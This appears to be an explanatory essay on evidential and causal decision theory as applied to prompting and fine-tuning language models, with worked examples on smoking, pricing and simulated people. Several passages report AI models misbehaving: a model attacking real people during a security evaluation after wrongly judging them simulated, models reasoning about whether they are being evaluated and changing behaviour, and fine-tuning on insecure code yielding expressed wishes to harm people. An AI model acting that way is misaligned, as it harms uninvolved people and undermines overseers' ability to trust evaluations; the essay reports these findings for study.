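# Prompts as evidence or as interventions: evidential and causal decision theory applied to language models

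## Background: evidence, causes and what a prompt does

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are rival accounts of rational choice under uncertainty. On both accounts, a person should multiply the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total. The theories differ in which probability they use. EDT uses the probability of the outcome given that the person performs the act, so anything the act is evidence for can count for or against it. CDT counts only what the act would cause. The two theories lead to the same choice in most everyday cases, and philosophers have argued since the late 1960s about the cases in which they don't.

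The same distinction matters to people who use language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and gives probabilities for how it continues. Users often want to know what would happen if somebody did a certain thing, so they write a sentence in which somebody does it and look at the continuation. The continuation reflects what tends to accompany such a sentence, for whatever reason. Whether it answers the question depends on why the action and the outcome go together, and decision theorists have studied a very similar problem for half a century.

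### From text to probabilities

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Developers train it on a very large body of text by gradually adjusting its internal settings to give more probability to the tokens that actually came next. To write, the model draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text.

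Multiply the next-token probabilities along a passage, and the product is the model's probability for the whole passage. Now take a prompt x (the text a user supplies) and a possible continuation y. The product along y alone equals P(x followed by y) divided by P(x). That ratio has the form of a conditional probability, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the standard definition:

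P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Supplying a prompt is therefore a case of conditioning, which means restricting a probability distribution to the cases that match an observation. The distribution can be pictured as a library in which likelier texts have more copies. Conditioning on the prompt removes every book that does not open with those words, and the possible continuations are what follows in the remaining books. This calculation does not take into account that a user made up the opening.

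So far this concerns only strings of text. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a prompt also shifts a model's picture of the world. They compare a model's training data to a camera's output. A camera turns the world into pictures, and the writing, scraping and filtering of web pages turns the world into a body of text. To predict the next picture well, a system needs some estimate of what is in front of the lens, including things the camera does not show. Similarly, to predict text well, a system needs some estimate of the circumstances in which people write it, because those circumstances heavily influence what they write.

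If that is right, a prompt changes the probabilities of whatever would have led to it, including events earlier than those it describes. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, someone who learns that buried treasure will be discovered in Toronto tomorrow should conclude that it was already in the ground yesterday. They offer the predictive description of language models as a hypothesis, and claim only that it plausibly fitted the models of 2023. The first alternative they list is that a language model is a loose collection of heuristics. Here, "predictor" means any system that gives probabilities for what comes next based on what came before, however it arrives at them.

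A base model is trained only to predict text, and it continues a prompt as a document might continue. An assistant starts as a base model, which its developers then tune towards answers that people rate highly. Hubinger and colleagues concede that, after this tuning, prediction may no longer be the best description of what the model does.

### Two ways to weigh an act

For an act A with possible outcomes O, EDT ranks acts by the sum

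Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

where U(O), the utility of the outcome, is a number for how much the person wants it. Each outcome has to cover everything the person cares about. Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its best-known form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965).

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* applies the sum to a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. If she studies, she misses out on fun, so a pass is worth 1 to her and a failure −8. If she doesn't study, a pass is worth 5 and a failure −2. The sum is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 for studying and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying, so she should study. A causal decision theorist would agree, since studying is evidence that she will pass precisely because it helps her pass.

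The sum measures how welcome the news of the act would be. Under EDT, one should choose the act that one would be most pleased to learn one had chosen, but this news can be good or bad for reasons unrelated to the act's effects. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, lists some of the absurdities that seem to follow. People who go to the doctor are more often seriously ill than people who stay at home, so patients would stay at home to lower the chance that they are ill. Falling barometer readings are associated with storms, so people would tamper with barometers to improve the weather. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, called this kind of behavior "managing the news".

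CDT begins from another question. When a person weighs a major decision, wrote Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, it is rational to ask of each act "what would happen if he performed that act". They separated two quantities that earlier theory had run together. One measures how auspicious an act is and uses ordinary conditional probabilities; the other measures how effective it is, and uses the probabilities of statements of the form "if I were to do A, then O would happen". In the notation that Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced for the effects of actions, the second quantity becomes

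Σ P(O | do(A)) × U(O)

The two formulas differ only in the "do".

### What "do" removes

Researchers who study causation often draw it as a graph, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. In the barometer's graph, air pressure has one arrow to the barometer's reading and another to the weather, but no arrow joins the reading and the weather. The two are still correlated because air pressure affects both. A common cause like this is called a confounder, and it makes each of its effects evidence for the other even if neither affects the other.

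A person can learn about the air pressure, and through it the coming storm, by reading the barometer but not by pushing its needle. Pushing the needle is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. On the graph, an intervention deletes every arrow that points into the variable and keeps all the others. The variable's effects still respond to it, but its causes and their other effects do not.

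If the graph has no hidden common causes, the probability of any full combination of values is the product of the probabilities of each variable's value given its direct causes. We compute the result of an intervention by removing the factor for the variable that has been set and keeping the rest. Randomized trials try to carry out this removal physically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trial of a drug for high blood pressure, where a coin toss decides who gets the drug, so that education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it, as they normally would.

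The notation can mislead, according to the same entry. P(O | do(A)) looks like a conditional probability, but do(A) is not an event in the original distribution, so we cannot find this probability simply by keeping the cases in which A occurs. We also need to know something about the arrows in the causal graph.

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), brought this machinery into decision theory. They thought much of the dispute between evidential and causal decision theorists was misplaced and came down to the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. Not all causal decision theorists have adopted their formulation. Lewis and Brian Skyrms had already built causal information into the possible states of the world, without a "do" operator. Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, argues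 that repairing the problems in Glymour and Meek's version leads back to roughly what Lewis and Skyrms had. The versions agree on simple cases like the one that follows.

### The smoking lesion

Smoking causes cancer, but in the 1950s, when it became widely known that smokers get cancer far more often than other people, tobacco companies promoted the idea that a genetic disposition might cause both the desire to smoke and the disease. Philosophers kept this false explanation as a thought experiment because it has a simple causal structure, with a gene or a lesion as the common cause.

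Suppose that 20% of people have a certain lesion. Among people with the lesion, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of those without it. Cancer affects 50% of people with the lesion and 5% of those without it, whether or not they smoke. A thousand people would divide as follows, with the number of cancer cases in brackets.

| | Smoke | Do not smoke | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 160 (80) | 40 (20) | 200 (100) |
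| No lesion | 160 (8) | 640 (32) | 800 (40) |
| All | 320 (88) | 680 (52) | 1,000 (140) |

Of the 320 smokers, 88 get cancer, so P(cancer | smoke) = 88/320 = 27.5%. Of the 680 non-smokers, 52 do, so P(cancer | not smoke) = 52/680, or about 7.6%. Smokers are more than three and a half times as likely to get cancer, but the difference is due entirely to the lesion, not to smoking. Half of the smokers have the lesion, compared with only about 6% of the non-smokers.

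Now intervene. The graph has one arrow from the lesion to smoking and one from the lesion to cancer, and do(smoke) deletes the first. If some outside force made all thousand people smoke, 200 of them would still have the lesion and 800 would not. The probability of cancer is then

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14%

If the same force kept all thousand from smoking, the sum would contain exactly the same terms, so P(cancer | do(not smoke)) is also 14%. The two calculations differ in a single place. Conditioning on smoking raises the probability of the lesion from 20% to 50%; an intervention leaves it at 20%. (That 14% is also the rate in the population as a whole is a result of smoking's being harmless here. If it did some damage of its own, the two interventions would give two different figures.)

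*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns smoking a utility of 1, cancer −10, and a life with neither 0. EDT then scores smoking at 0.275 × (−9) + 0.725 × 1 = −1.75 and abstaining at 0.076 × (−10), or about −0.76, so it recommends abstaining. CDT scores smoking at 0.14 × (−9) + 0.86 × 1 = −0.4 and abstaining at −1.4, so it recommends smoking. The CDT scores differ by exactly 1, the utility of smoking, because the choice can affect nothing else. On these probabilities, EDT recommends abstaining whenever cancer is more than about five times as bad as smoking is pleasant, whereas CDT recommends smoking if it is pleasant at all.

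Many people find EDT's advice here plainly wrong. The person gives up something enjoyable, which makes cancer statistically less likely but does nothing to prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a gentler variant in which a potassium deficiency makes a woman named Cheryl eat bananas and also gives her migraines. In its simplest form, EDT would have her skip the banana. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, attributes the mistake to "naive" EDT, which takes its conditional probabilities uncritically. The word "naive" matters because defenders of EDT deny that their theory, properly applied, gives this advice. Vassend's diagnosis starts from the fact that the common cause screens off smoking from cancer. Once one knows whether a person has the common cause, learning whether they smoke doesn't change the probability that they have cancer. In the top row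 of the table, for example, the proportion is the same in one cell (80 out of 160) as in the next (20 out of 40).

The debate began with Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A very good predictor of such choices has already put $1 million in the opaque box if they predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if they predicted that the person would take both. If the predictions are right 95% of the time, EDT calculates an expected payoff of $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking both, so it favors taking one. CDT favors taking both, because the contents are already settled and taking both yields $1,000 more in either case. The usual argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply, according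 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, that the problem rewards irrationality. There is still no consensus on which choice is rational.

### The lesion as a prompt

Suppose the people of the lesion world write about their lives, and somebody trains a predictor on what they write. Assume that every life is equally likely to be recorded, that doctors always report what they find, and that the cancer cases in the table are those doctors have found by age sixty. A user then gives the predictor this prompt: "He has smoked since he was twenty. At sixty his doctor tells him..."

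An accurate predictor will continue the prompt with cancer in about 27.5% of its samples. If the first sentence says that he has never smoked, the rate falls to about 7.6%. Without the first sentence, it is 14%, the rate for everybody. The two prompts that mention smoking therefore reproduce the two conditional probabilities, and neither gives the 14% that holds under an intervention.

This is because the opening sentence doesn't specify why the man smoked, so the continuations cover people who smoke for the usual reasons, half of whom have the lesion, as the table showed. The continuations need not mention a lesion, and the predictor need not represent one. A system that had learned only how often cancer follows smoking in the text would produce the same 27.5%, so nobody could tell from this number alone whether a predictor had learned the causal graph or only the correlation.

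The 27.5% figure is also correct, and an insurer who knows only that an applicant smokes should use it. But a twenty-year-old man who runs both prompts and sees a difference of 20 percentage points would be wrong to take it for the harm that smoking would do him, because in the lesion world that harm is zero. If he then multiplies the two percentages by his utilities, he has carried out the naive form of the EDT calculation, perhaps without having heard of EDT.

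The percentages are harder to interpret for real text, because people don't choose at random which lives to write about. A story that opens with forty years of smoking and then sends the man to his doctor usually leads to bad news, since few writers would include the visit if the doctor had nothing to report. A model trained on such stories may well give cancer a much higher probability than 27.5%, even if it has every medical fact right. A prompt can only impose what Hubinger and colleagues call an observation conditional, which is a condition on what someone would see or write rather than on what is true. The sentence about smoking is therefore evidence about why somebody wrote it as well as about the man's lesion.

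## The evidential view: a prompt tells the model what has been observed

Training gives a reason to read a prompt as an observation. Someone wrote every opening in a base model's training text for their own reasons, and the model predicts what follows better if it infers those reasons. The openings were not assigned at random, as treatments are in a drug trial. A user's prompt has the same form as these openings, so the model continues it as it would a text found in the world.

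Hubinger and colleagues describe prompting as conditioning on a certain string of tokens existing in the world and reaching the training data. The continuation is then a sample from the worlds in which that happened. These worlds are possibilities to which the model assigns some probability. If the string is unusual, most of the probability goes to the circumstances most likely to have led somebody to write it.

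### Backwards to the causes, forwards to the text

The comparison of training data to a camera's output implies a procedure with two steps. Given a prompt, a predictor first works out which hidden states of the world would probably have produced it, and then what further text those states would produce. If x is the prompt, y the continuation and z the hidden state, then

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

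where the sum runs over the possible hidden states. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, use an equation of this form in which z is the state of the speaker: their emotions, beliefs and goals. Hubinger and colleagues think that z has to cover more than the author, because what people write depends so much on their surroundings. They expect a model to represent the author's immediate environment in some detail and distant events only roughly.

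In the smoking prompt from the lesion world, z is whether the man has the lesion, and the sum is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 27.5%. The first number in each product comes from the backward step, the inference from the man's smoking to whether he already had the lesion, as in the example of the treasure in Toronto.

The quality of the inference depends on what the model knows. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that reads that Evan Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. If it knows little about him, it might infer that he moved to be near family. A model that knew he had grown up in the Bay Area might instead infer that there had been an earthquake. The same prompt would then lead to very different continuations, even though neither model reasoned incorrectly.

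The evidential view does not require a model to contain the sum above. When a reader questioned the idea on the forum version of Hubinger and colleagues' paper, a co-author replied that backward inference was a way to think about models, and that they did not expect a model to carry it out literally.

### Observing a claim and observing a fact

Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault to illustrate the limits of an observation conditional. A user can ask for worlds in which the camera still shows the diamond tomorrow. In some of those worlds the diamond is safe, and in others a thief has taken it and put a picture of it in front of the lens. To single out the first kind, the user has to add observations that would be unlikely in the second.

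They also tested such a conditional on text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, set to pick the most likely token at each step. They first gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". (Alignment is the task of getting AI systems to do what people intend.) The model wrote that unfortunately there was no single solution, then gave general advice. They then put "ARC Technical Report:" in front of the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, which works on the problem. The model wrote an introduction saying that the report presented a full solution and outlining what it would cover.

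A human reader might well draw the same inference. Most papers with the first title would disappoint, while a technical report from a specialist group is more likely to solve the problem, or at least to claim that it does. Hubinger and colleagues call this last possibility the key issue with all observation conditionals. They had a prediction of an article that claims to solve alignment, but they could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt at a solution. The demonstration also illustrates the idea more than it tests it, because it used a single output for each title, from a model that had already been tuned.

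Adding observations to a prompt can make it more likely that a text is what it claims to be. For a user who wants a real textbook on alignment and not an April Fools' joke, Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on the book being online on several days, not having appeared on April 1, and having been analyzed in detail by other sources. Developers could also label each training text with its date and web address, so that a user could condition on an article appearing at nytimes.com and not just on the words "New York Times". The label is still an observation, since it can be wrong or faked.

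### Where the evidential answer is the one wanted

Backward inference makes a short prompt useful. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a researcher starting a project, then asking for an observation of the outcome a year later. The user specifies nothing about the year in between, so the model has to fill it in using everything the opening suggests about the researcher's ability, field and resources. The model would have much less to go on if it treated the opening words as stipulations with no bearing on what came before them.

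Some questions, such as forecasts of a process that the person asking will leave alone, call for evidential reasoning. Someone who reads that the barometer has fallen and wants to know whether to take an umbrella should use the correlation between barometers and storms, even though air pressure is a common cause of both.

In diagnosis, the answer is the backward step from effect to cause. Of the 140 people with cancer in the lesion world, 100 have the lesion, so a report of cancer raises the probability of the lesion from 20% to about 71%. If an experimenter had given people cancer at random, having cancer would not be evidence of the lesion, and the probability would stay at 20%. A doctor diagnosing a patient wants the 71% figure. A mechanic listening to an engine, or a programmer who pastes in an error message and asks what went wrong, also wants to infer the cause from an observed effect.

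Imitating an author is a third case. A user who supplies three of a colleague's emails and asks for a fourth wants the model to infer as much as it can about the colleague. Kang and colleagues argue that short samples of a person's dialogue can tie a base model to that person, whereas a list of demographic traits fits many people. If a user runs the same list twice, the model may produce two people whose other traits conflict. Kang and colleagues don't count this as a model error, because the list describes a population and each run draws one member of it. The user can avoid such conflicts by adding each new trait to the prompt, or by starting with a long life story.

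Kang and colleagues also warn that text records what people say, which is not always what they do. If a user asks a simulated person what they will do, the answer will be an intention, and people often fail to carry out their intentions. Kang and colleagues recommend moving the story forward and asking what the person has just done, because people's accounts of past actions are mostly accurate. This is advice about choosing the right observation conditional, which they argue for but do not test.

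### The prompt as evidence of its own origin

If a model infers what would have produced the prompt, it can infer who is typing and why. The wording may indicate traits that the user never mentions, and later experiments have measured this. A request for exceptionally good work may make an AI more likely than a human to be the author of that work. A prompt may also look like something people would write only to test a model.

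Hubinger and colleagues found early and uneven signs of such inference. They showed text-davinci-002, another GPT-3.5 model, excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether they were authentic. When they changed the date of an article it had accepted to one after 2022, the model often rejected it, as if text from the future had to be fiction. But it accepted an article about snow in New York dated July.

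More recent models raise the question of their own situation much more often. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, states that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in a pre-release test. Considering this possibility sometimes seems to change what a model does, though it needn't. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites an Anthropic audit in which signs inside the model linked a belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of the effect's size or direction.

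A model's inference about the origin of a prompt can also be wrong. During a security evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated as part of the test. This error may not fully explain the attacks, because the model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

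### Conditioning by fine-tuning

A prompt can fix only particular tokens in particular places. Hubinger and colleagues call this a direct condition ("we observe the following sequence") and distinguish it from an indirect one ("we observe some sequence satisfying the following conditions"). For example, a user can supply the first line of a story, but no opening words can impose the condition that readers will find the whole story cheerful. Asking for a cheerful story only sets the condition that somebody asked for one, and such a request isn't always followed by a cheerful story.

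Fine-tuning, which means training a model further after its initial training, can impose indirect conditions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole texts, a person or program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring texts more probable. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities, known as a KL penalty. Hubinger and colleagues cite a result by Korbak and colleagues that, with this penalty, training moves towards

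P_new(x) ∝ P(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

where x is now a complete text, r(x) is its score, β is the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means that the right-hand side needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The original model supplies the starting probabilities and the score plays the part of the evidence.

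Suppose 30% of a model's stories are cheerful, and cheerful stories score 1 while all others score 0. Training would raise the share of cheerful stories to about 54% with β = 1, and to about 98% with β = 0.2. As β shrinks towards zero, the distribution approaches the original one conditioned on cheerfulness. The proportions among the cheerful stories don't change, so if cheerful stories about weddings were twice as common as cheerful stories about reunions before training, they should be twice as common afterwards.

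The drawback of this flexibility is that the developer may not know what the condition is, whereas with a prompt the developer at least knows which words the model was conditioned on. Giving a score of 1 if a picture contains a cat and 0 otherwise amounts to conditioning on the picture containing a cat. The condition is less clear when the reward is for helpfulness. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it might be "This is a very helpful AI", or it might be that the AI is pretending to be helpful, and both would score well in training.

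### Do tuned models still predict?

Most people use assistants that have had a good deal of such training, so the evidential account of prompting may not apply to them. The optimistic view, which Hubinger and colleagues call the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis, is that a tuned model is still a predictor, with an extra condition built in. They thought this plausible but uncertain and described two ways it could fail. First, a model learns to predict people who pursue goals, and training might repurpose that machinery to pursue the model's own goals and discard the rest of the predictor. Second, the right condition might be so complicated that training would more easily find a system that simply works out how to score well.

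By 2026 there was much more evidence, and a good part of it counts against the hypothesis in its simple form. Kang and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions across several families of open models, all small by current standards (7 to 24 billion parameters). Each model wrote the next human message in a real conversation. The researchers scored how closely these messages overlapped with human ones, on a scale where 1 means the two sets are statistically indistinguishable. The base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three collections of conversations, and the tuned versions scored substantially lower.

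In one example, a person planning a trip had a private list of ten preferences, including outdoor seating, and the other side opened by asking how they were. The human and the base model both said they were fine. The tuned model said it was good and immediately asked for places with outdoor seating. Tuned models averaged 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for humans. The tuned models had been instructed to simulate a user, so the result may reflect how they play a role more than what they would predict without one.

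Simpler tasks show a similar decline. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions on five target distributions. It measured total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Tuning increased the average distance from the target by 0.15 for a Llama model, 0.26 for a Mistral model and 0.34 for a Qwen model. The Mistral model's developers say they tuned it to imitate example answers, without reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause. But the base models were also unreliable, and all three failed on both targets with five options.

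Tuning also harms calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and tuning worsens their calibration even when it improves their accuracy. The conversational format causes part of this, since tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested tuned models only in the chat format, so they could not separate the effects of format and training.

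The best reply is that a tuned model predicts something narrower, namely what one character would say. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model can simulate many characters and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view overconfidence is no objection, because an accurate prediction of an overconfident character will be overconfident. It is also unsurprising that the model imitates ordinary people badly if training has largely settled who is speaking. Kang and colleagues similarly say that after tuning, the personality in z hardly depends on the prompt.

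Marks and colleagues' most persuasive evidence concerns what models learn from examples. Researchers trained models to write insecure code for ordinary programming requests, and in unrelated conversations the models began to express a desire to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. This makes sense if training on an example works like updating on evidence about the character who wrote it. Insecure code suggests malice when nobody asked for it, but a request already explains why the code is there, so the code no longer suggests malice.

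Tuned models still behave much like base models outside the chat format. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a conversation. The model treated the words as part of a programming notebook file and completed the file instead of writing a poem.

It is hard to say what would refute the hypothesis, because almost any change in a model's probabilities is equivalent to conditioning on something, as long as it doesn't make previously impossible text possible. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes training with a KL penalty as redistributing probability within the original distribution, which is compatible with the hypothesis but gives it little support. Tuning also often narrows a model's outputs. Hubinger and colleagues call this a departure from the theoretical result,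 but it could come from a score that strongly favors a few texts. The hypothesis is informative only if someone can state the condition and use it to predict what the model will do with new prompts.

Marks and colleagues conclude that equating fine-tuning with conditioning is somewhat too strong. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to set one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. Heads means a probability question about dice, and tails means a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result. The model continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, and with the sides swapped, it favored whichever outcome led to the task the Assistant preferred, while the base model stayed near 50%. In each case the model was predicting the user's words, not the Assistant's.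 Training may have taught it that conversations like this one turn out harmlessly, which would still be a kind of conditioning, though not one anybody intended. A tuned model's forecasts can therefore lean towards what the Assistant would like to happen, even when the evidence in the prompt favors neither outcome.

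## The causal view: a user choosing an action needs a different answer

The evidential answer suits forecasts and diagnoses because they leave the world as it is. But someone choosing an action needs to know what effect it would have. Causal decision theorists point out that P(Y | A) doesn't measure the effect of A on Y when the two share a cause, even if a model reports that probability perfectly.

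### The seller's question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives "What happens if we double the price?" as a typical question that sales records alone cannot answer. The records show how customers behaved when something, such as a shortage or a sudden fashion for the product, had raised the price. Unless the seller reproduces those market conditions, customers may react quite differently. According to Pearl, more records of the same kind don't help.

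Researchers already use language models to answer this kind of question. *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026) describes a simulator in which a model gives purchase probabilities for a range of invented customers, and applies it to a pair of H&M trousers. The simulator produces a distribution of possible demand for each candidate price. The seller can then choose the price with the highest expected revenue, or a more cautious one that does best on average in the worst quarter of outcomes. Both choices depend on how customers would respond to a price the seller has set, which may differ from what they do when they happen to come across the trousers at that price.

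### Two averages

Let A be the action that the prompt describes, Y the outcome, and X the background conditions, meaning whatever was settled beforehand and influences A, Y or both. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(Y | A) = Σ P(Y | A, x) × P(x | A)

where the sum runs over the possible backgrounds x. Under an intervention, A carries no information about the background, so each x keeps the probability it had before:

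P(Y | do(A)) = Σ P(Y | A, x) × P(x)

The factor P(Y | A, x) is the same in both lines. Pearl's *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (1994) explains why: once we know a variable's value and its direct causes, it is superfluous to find out whether somebody set that value or it came about by itself. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the gap:

P(Y | A) − P(Y | do(A)) = Σ P(Y | A, x) × [P(x | A) − P(x)]

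The gap therefore depends on how far A shifts the probabilities of the backgrounds and how much the backgrounds affect the outcome. With two possible backgrounds, the gap is the shift multiplied by the difference in outcomes. In the smoking lesion case, that is 0.3 × 0.45, or 13.5 points, which is the difference between 27.5% and 14%.

Causal decision theorists who do without the "do" operator weight the background in the same way. In Brian Skyrms's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, K stands for a full description of the factors outside a person's influence and C for factors the person may influence, and an act's score is

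Σ P(K) × Σ P(C | K, A) × U(C, K, A)

Put P(K | A) in place of P(K), and this becomes the evidential formula.

Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, write out the same two averages for systems that produce text with a requested attribute. If the attribute is the subject's gender, a system that conditions on it tends to write about nurses and yoga teachers when asked for a woman's biography, and about architects and attorneys when asked for a man's. Hu and Li instead draw the subject's background from its overall distribution, then write the text.

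*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to simulated people. A real person already has their traits before an experiment begins. In a simulation, the user gives the model a brief description of a person along with the treatment, and the model fills in the remaining traits to fit both. The paper gives the example of two health-coaching programs that each talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. If one coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may make that coach's man a serious athlete and the other man less active. If the less active man reports being more satisfied, his coach may have been better, or he may have been easier to please.

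### A drink at two prices

Suppose a soft drink costs either $4 or $8, and customers see it equally often in supermarkets and airport kiosks. Kiosks charge the high price 90% of the time and supermarkets 10%. Travelers have few alternatives, so 90% of kiosk customers buy the drink at $4 and 70% still buy it at $8. In supermarkets, 50% buy it at $4 and 10% at $8. A thousand visits would divide as follows, with the number of purchases in brackets.

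| | $4 | $8 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiosk | 50 (45) | 450 (315) | 500 (360) |
| Supermarket | 450 (225) | 50 (5) | 500 (230) |
| All | 500 (270) | 500 (320) | 1,000 (590) |

In each kind of shop, the drink sells worse at $8 than at $4. It seems to sell better at $8 in the bottom row, where customers buy it on 64% of visits, compared with 54% at $4. Nine in ten visits at $8 are to kiosks, compared with one in ten at $4, so the bottom row mostly compares travelers with supermarket shoppers.

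Now suppose the company that makes the drink fixes one price everywhere. Half of the customers will be in kiosks whichever price it chooses:

P(buy | do($4)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

P(buy | do($8)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40

Going from $4 to $8 would lose the company 30 sales per hundred visits, whereas the conditional figures suggest a gain of ten.

Lin and colleagues show how to split an observed difference into the true effect and a selection bias, which comes from comparing different people. Here the observed difference is +0.10 and the true effect is −0.30, so the bias should be +0.40. We can check this by keeping the price fixed and changing only the customers. At $8, the purchase rate rises from 16% for customers who usually see the low price to 64% for those who usually see the high one. At $4, it rises from 54% to 86%. These increases of 48 and 32 points average 40 points,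 or 0.40.

An error of this size doesn't always change the decision. If the company sells only the drink, it would take in $2.80 per visit at the low price and $3.20 at the high one. It should therefore charge $8, as the conditional figures also suggest, though the gain is 40 cents per visit rather than $2.96. But suppose everyone who buys the drink also buys a $2 snack. The company would then take in 0.70 × $6 = $4.20 per visit at the low price and 0.40 × $10 = $4.00 at the high one, so it should charge $4 for the drink. The conditional figures give $3.24 and $6.40, so a company that relied on them would charge $8.

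(A supermarket manager, who knows what kind of shop it is, needs neither average. The supermarket row gives the answer directly: raising the price would cut purchases from 50% of visits to 10%.)

### Two questions in the same words

If every visit is again equally likely to be written up, an accurate predictor trained on customers' accounts of these visits will continue the prompt "The drink costs $8. The customer decides to..." with a purchase 64% of the time.

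Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, discuss a very similar prompt, in which a grocery store customer sees a product at a certain price and decides whether to buy it. They point out that the prompt has two readings. The user may want to know what the customer does when somebody sets the price to that figure, or when the price happens to be that figure. For the drink at $8, the correct answers are 40% and 64%, respectively.

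They define a prompting strategy as a function s that assigns a prompt to each question a researcher might have. A strategy is ambiguous if it assigns the same prompt p to two questions, q₁ and q₂, that have different correct answers, a₁ and a₂. They prove that no model can answer every question correctly under an ambiguous strategy. Since s(q₁) = s(q₂) = p, a model f gives the same answer, f(p), to both questions. Because a₁ ≠ a₂, f(p) can't equal both, so the model gets at least one of the questions wrong.

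The proof assumes nothing about f except that its answer depends on the prompt, so it also applies to future models and to models fine-tuned on experimental data. Random sampling doesn't avoid the problem either, because the model's probability of writing "purchase" after p is a single number, which can't be both 0.40 and 0.64.

This theorem is close to a truism, and it implies only that a model must get at least one of the two questions wrong, not which one. If almost everyone who typed the prompt were planning to set a price, a model that always answered 40% would seldom mislead anyone. Gui and Toubia expect models to lean the other way because models learn mostly from observational data. The prompt p must also include everything the model receives, such as standing instructions and earlier conversation. A model that is free to write a paragraph could give both figures or ask which one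 the user wants, but a prompt that demands "purchase" or "not purchase" rules this out.

Adding detail to a prompt can make the problem worse. In another of Gui and Toubia's examples, the prompt describes a customer who has recently read an article about sugar and health and is looking at Coke priced at $4.99, with a soda tax and its sugar content stated. The researcher might be studying the effect of the price, the article or the sugar information. These are different experiments with different answers, and the prompt doesn't indicate which one the researcher means.

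### When the two answers agree

The causalist's objection applies only to some prompts. P(Y | A) and P(Y | do(A)) are equal when A is connected with Y only through A's own effects. To test for this, Pearl deletes every arrow that leaves A in the causal graph and checks whether an open path still joins A to Y. The two probabilities can differ only if such a path remains.

The test fails for the drink because a path runs from the price back to the kind of shop and then forward to the purchase. Researchers call this a back-door path because it begins with an arrow into A. Learning that the shop is a kiosk blocks the path, so the probability of a purchase at $8 is then 70% whether or not anyone has intervened. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) restates Pearl's rule as the absence of back-door paths, given what we have already observed. *Statistical Causality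 from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) gives a version that needs no graph, in which the two probabilities agree if, given A's value, Y does not depend on whether somebody set that value or it arose naturally.

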